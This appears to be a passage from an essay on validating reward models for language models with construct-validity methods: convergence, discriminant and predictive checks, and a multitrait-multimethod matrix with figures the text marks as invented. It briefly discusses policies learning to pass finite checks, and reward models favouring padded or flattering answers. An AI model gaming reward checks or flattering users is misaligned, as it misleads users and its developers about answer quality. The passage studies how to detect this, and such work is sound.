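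| Convergent: it agrees with other good measures | Scores track the verdicts users give after acting on the answers | Scores track only their immediate verdicts |
| Discriminant: it doesn't capture something else | Padding an answer with repetition doesn't raise its score | Most padded answers score higher |
| Predictive: it forecasts related facts | Users who get high-scoring answers less often have to ask again | They ask again just as often |
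| Hypothesis: it supports what we know about intent | A hint beats a full solution when a student asks for a hint, and loses when she asks for the solution | The full solution wins both times |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, a user may ask again because an answer interested her. But a reward model that had only learned to score long, confident answers highly would probably fail most of the rows, and its pairwise accuracy could be high despite all of these failures.

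Developers should first write down the predictions and the interpretation of intent behind them. When a prediction fails, the reward model may be wrong, the other measure may be wrong, or the prediction may misstate what users want. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem with fairness, where disputes that look technical are often about what "fairness" should mean.

#### Separating the quality from the method

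Campbell and Fiske proposed a more systematic check in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It measures at least two different qualities with at least two different methods and compares all the correlations. Suppose a developer has one reward model for accuracy and another for warmth, and experts rate the same answers on both qualities. The figures here are invented:

| | Reward model, accuracy | Reward model, warmth | Experts, accuracy |
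|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, warmth | 0.70 | | |
| Experts, accuracy | **0.45** | 0.40 | |
| Experts, warmth | 0.38 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same quality. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. By these criteria, the bold figures should be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between the reward models and the experts on different qualities, here 0.40 and 0.38, and the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method.

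The reward models fail the last test because they agree with each other (0.70) much more than either agrees with the experts. The experts see little connection between accuracy and warmth (0.20), so both reward models are probably responding to something else, such as length. A developer who looked only at the bold figures would have missed this, because those figures look respectable.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), which also evaluates reward models, shows why the criteria must be read strictly. It used two automatic methods to measure psychological traits in text, and their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper attributes this to the methods producing different absolute values, but that can't be the reason, because a correlation doesn't change when one method's scores are uniformly higher or more spread out. It also counts the equally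 low correlations between different traits in the methods' favor, even though two methods that measured nothing would produce the same pattern.

Agreement between measures is also weak evidence if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool U.S. courts use to predict whether defendants will commit new crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that count arrests, since all of them miss crimes that led to no arrest. An LLM judge and a reward model could likewise agree because they share a flaw. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves and behave, sensibly used human ratings as its main comparison and didn't let LLM judges rate models from their own provider.

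These methods are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, which found widespread failures to connect test questions with the abilities they were meant to measure.

Construct validity weakens the regress argument by dropping the assumption that a developer must pick one standard and keep it. It doesn't refute the argument, because every check in the table is a finite procedure that a policy could learn to pass. But a shortcut that wins users' immediate approval may still fail the padding test or fail to reduce repeat questions, and developers can add new checks after training ends. A developer who retrains a reward model until it passes the padding test has made that test a training target, so the next check should cover something the retraining didn't, such as whether the reward model now prefers answers that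 flatter the user.
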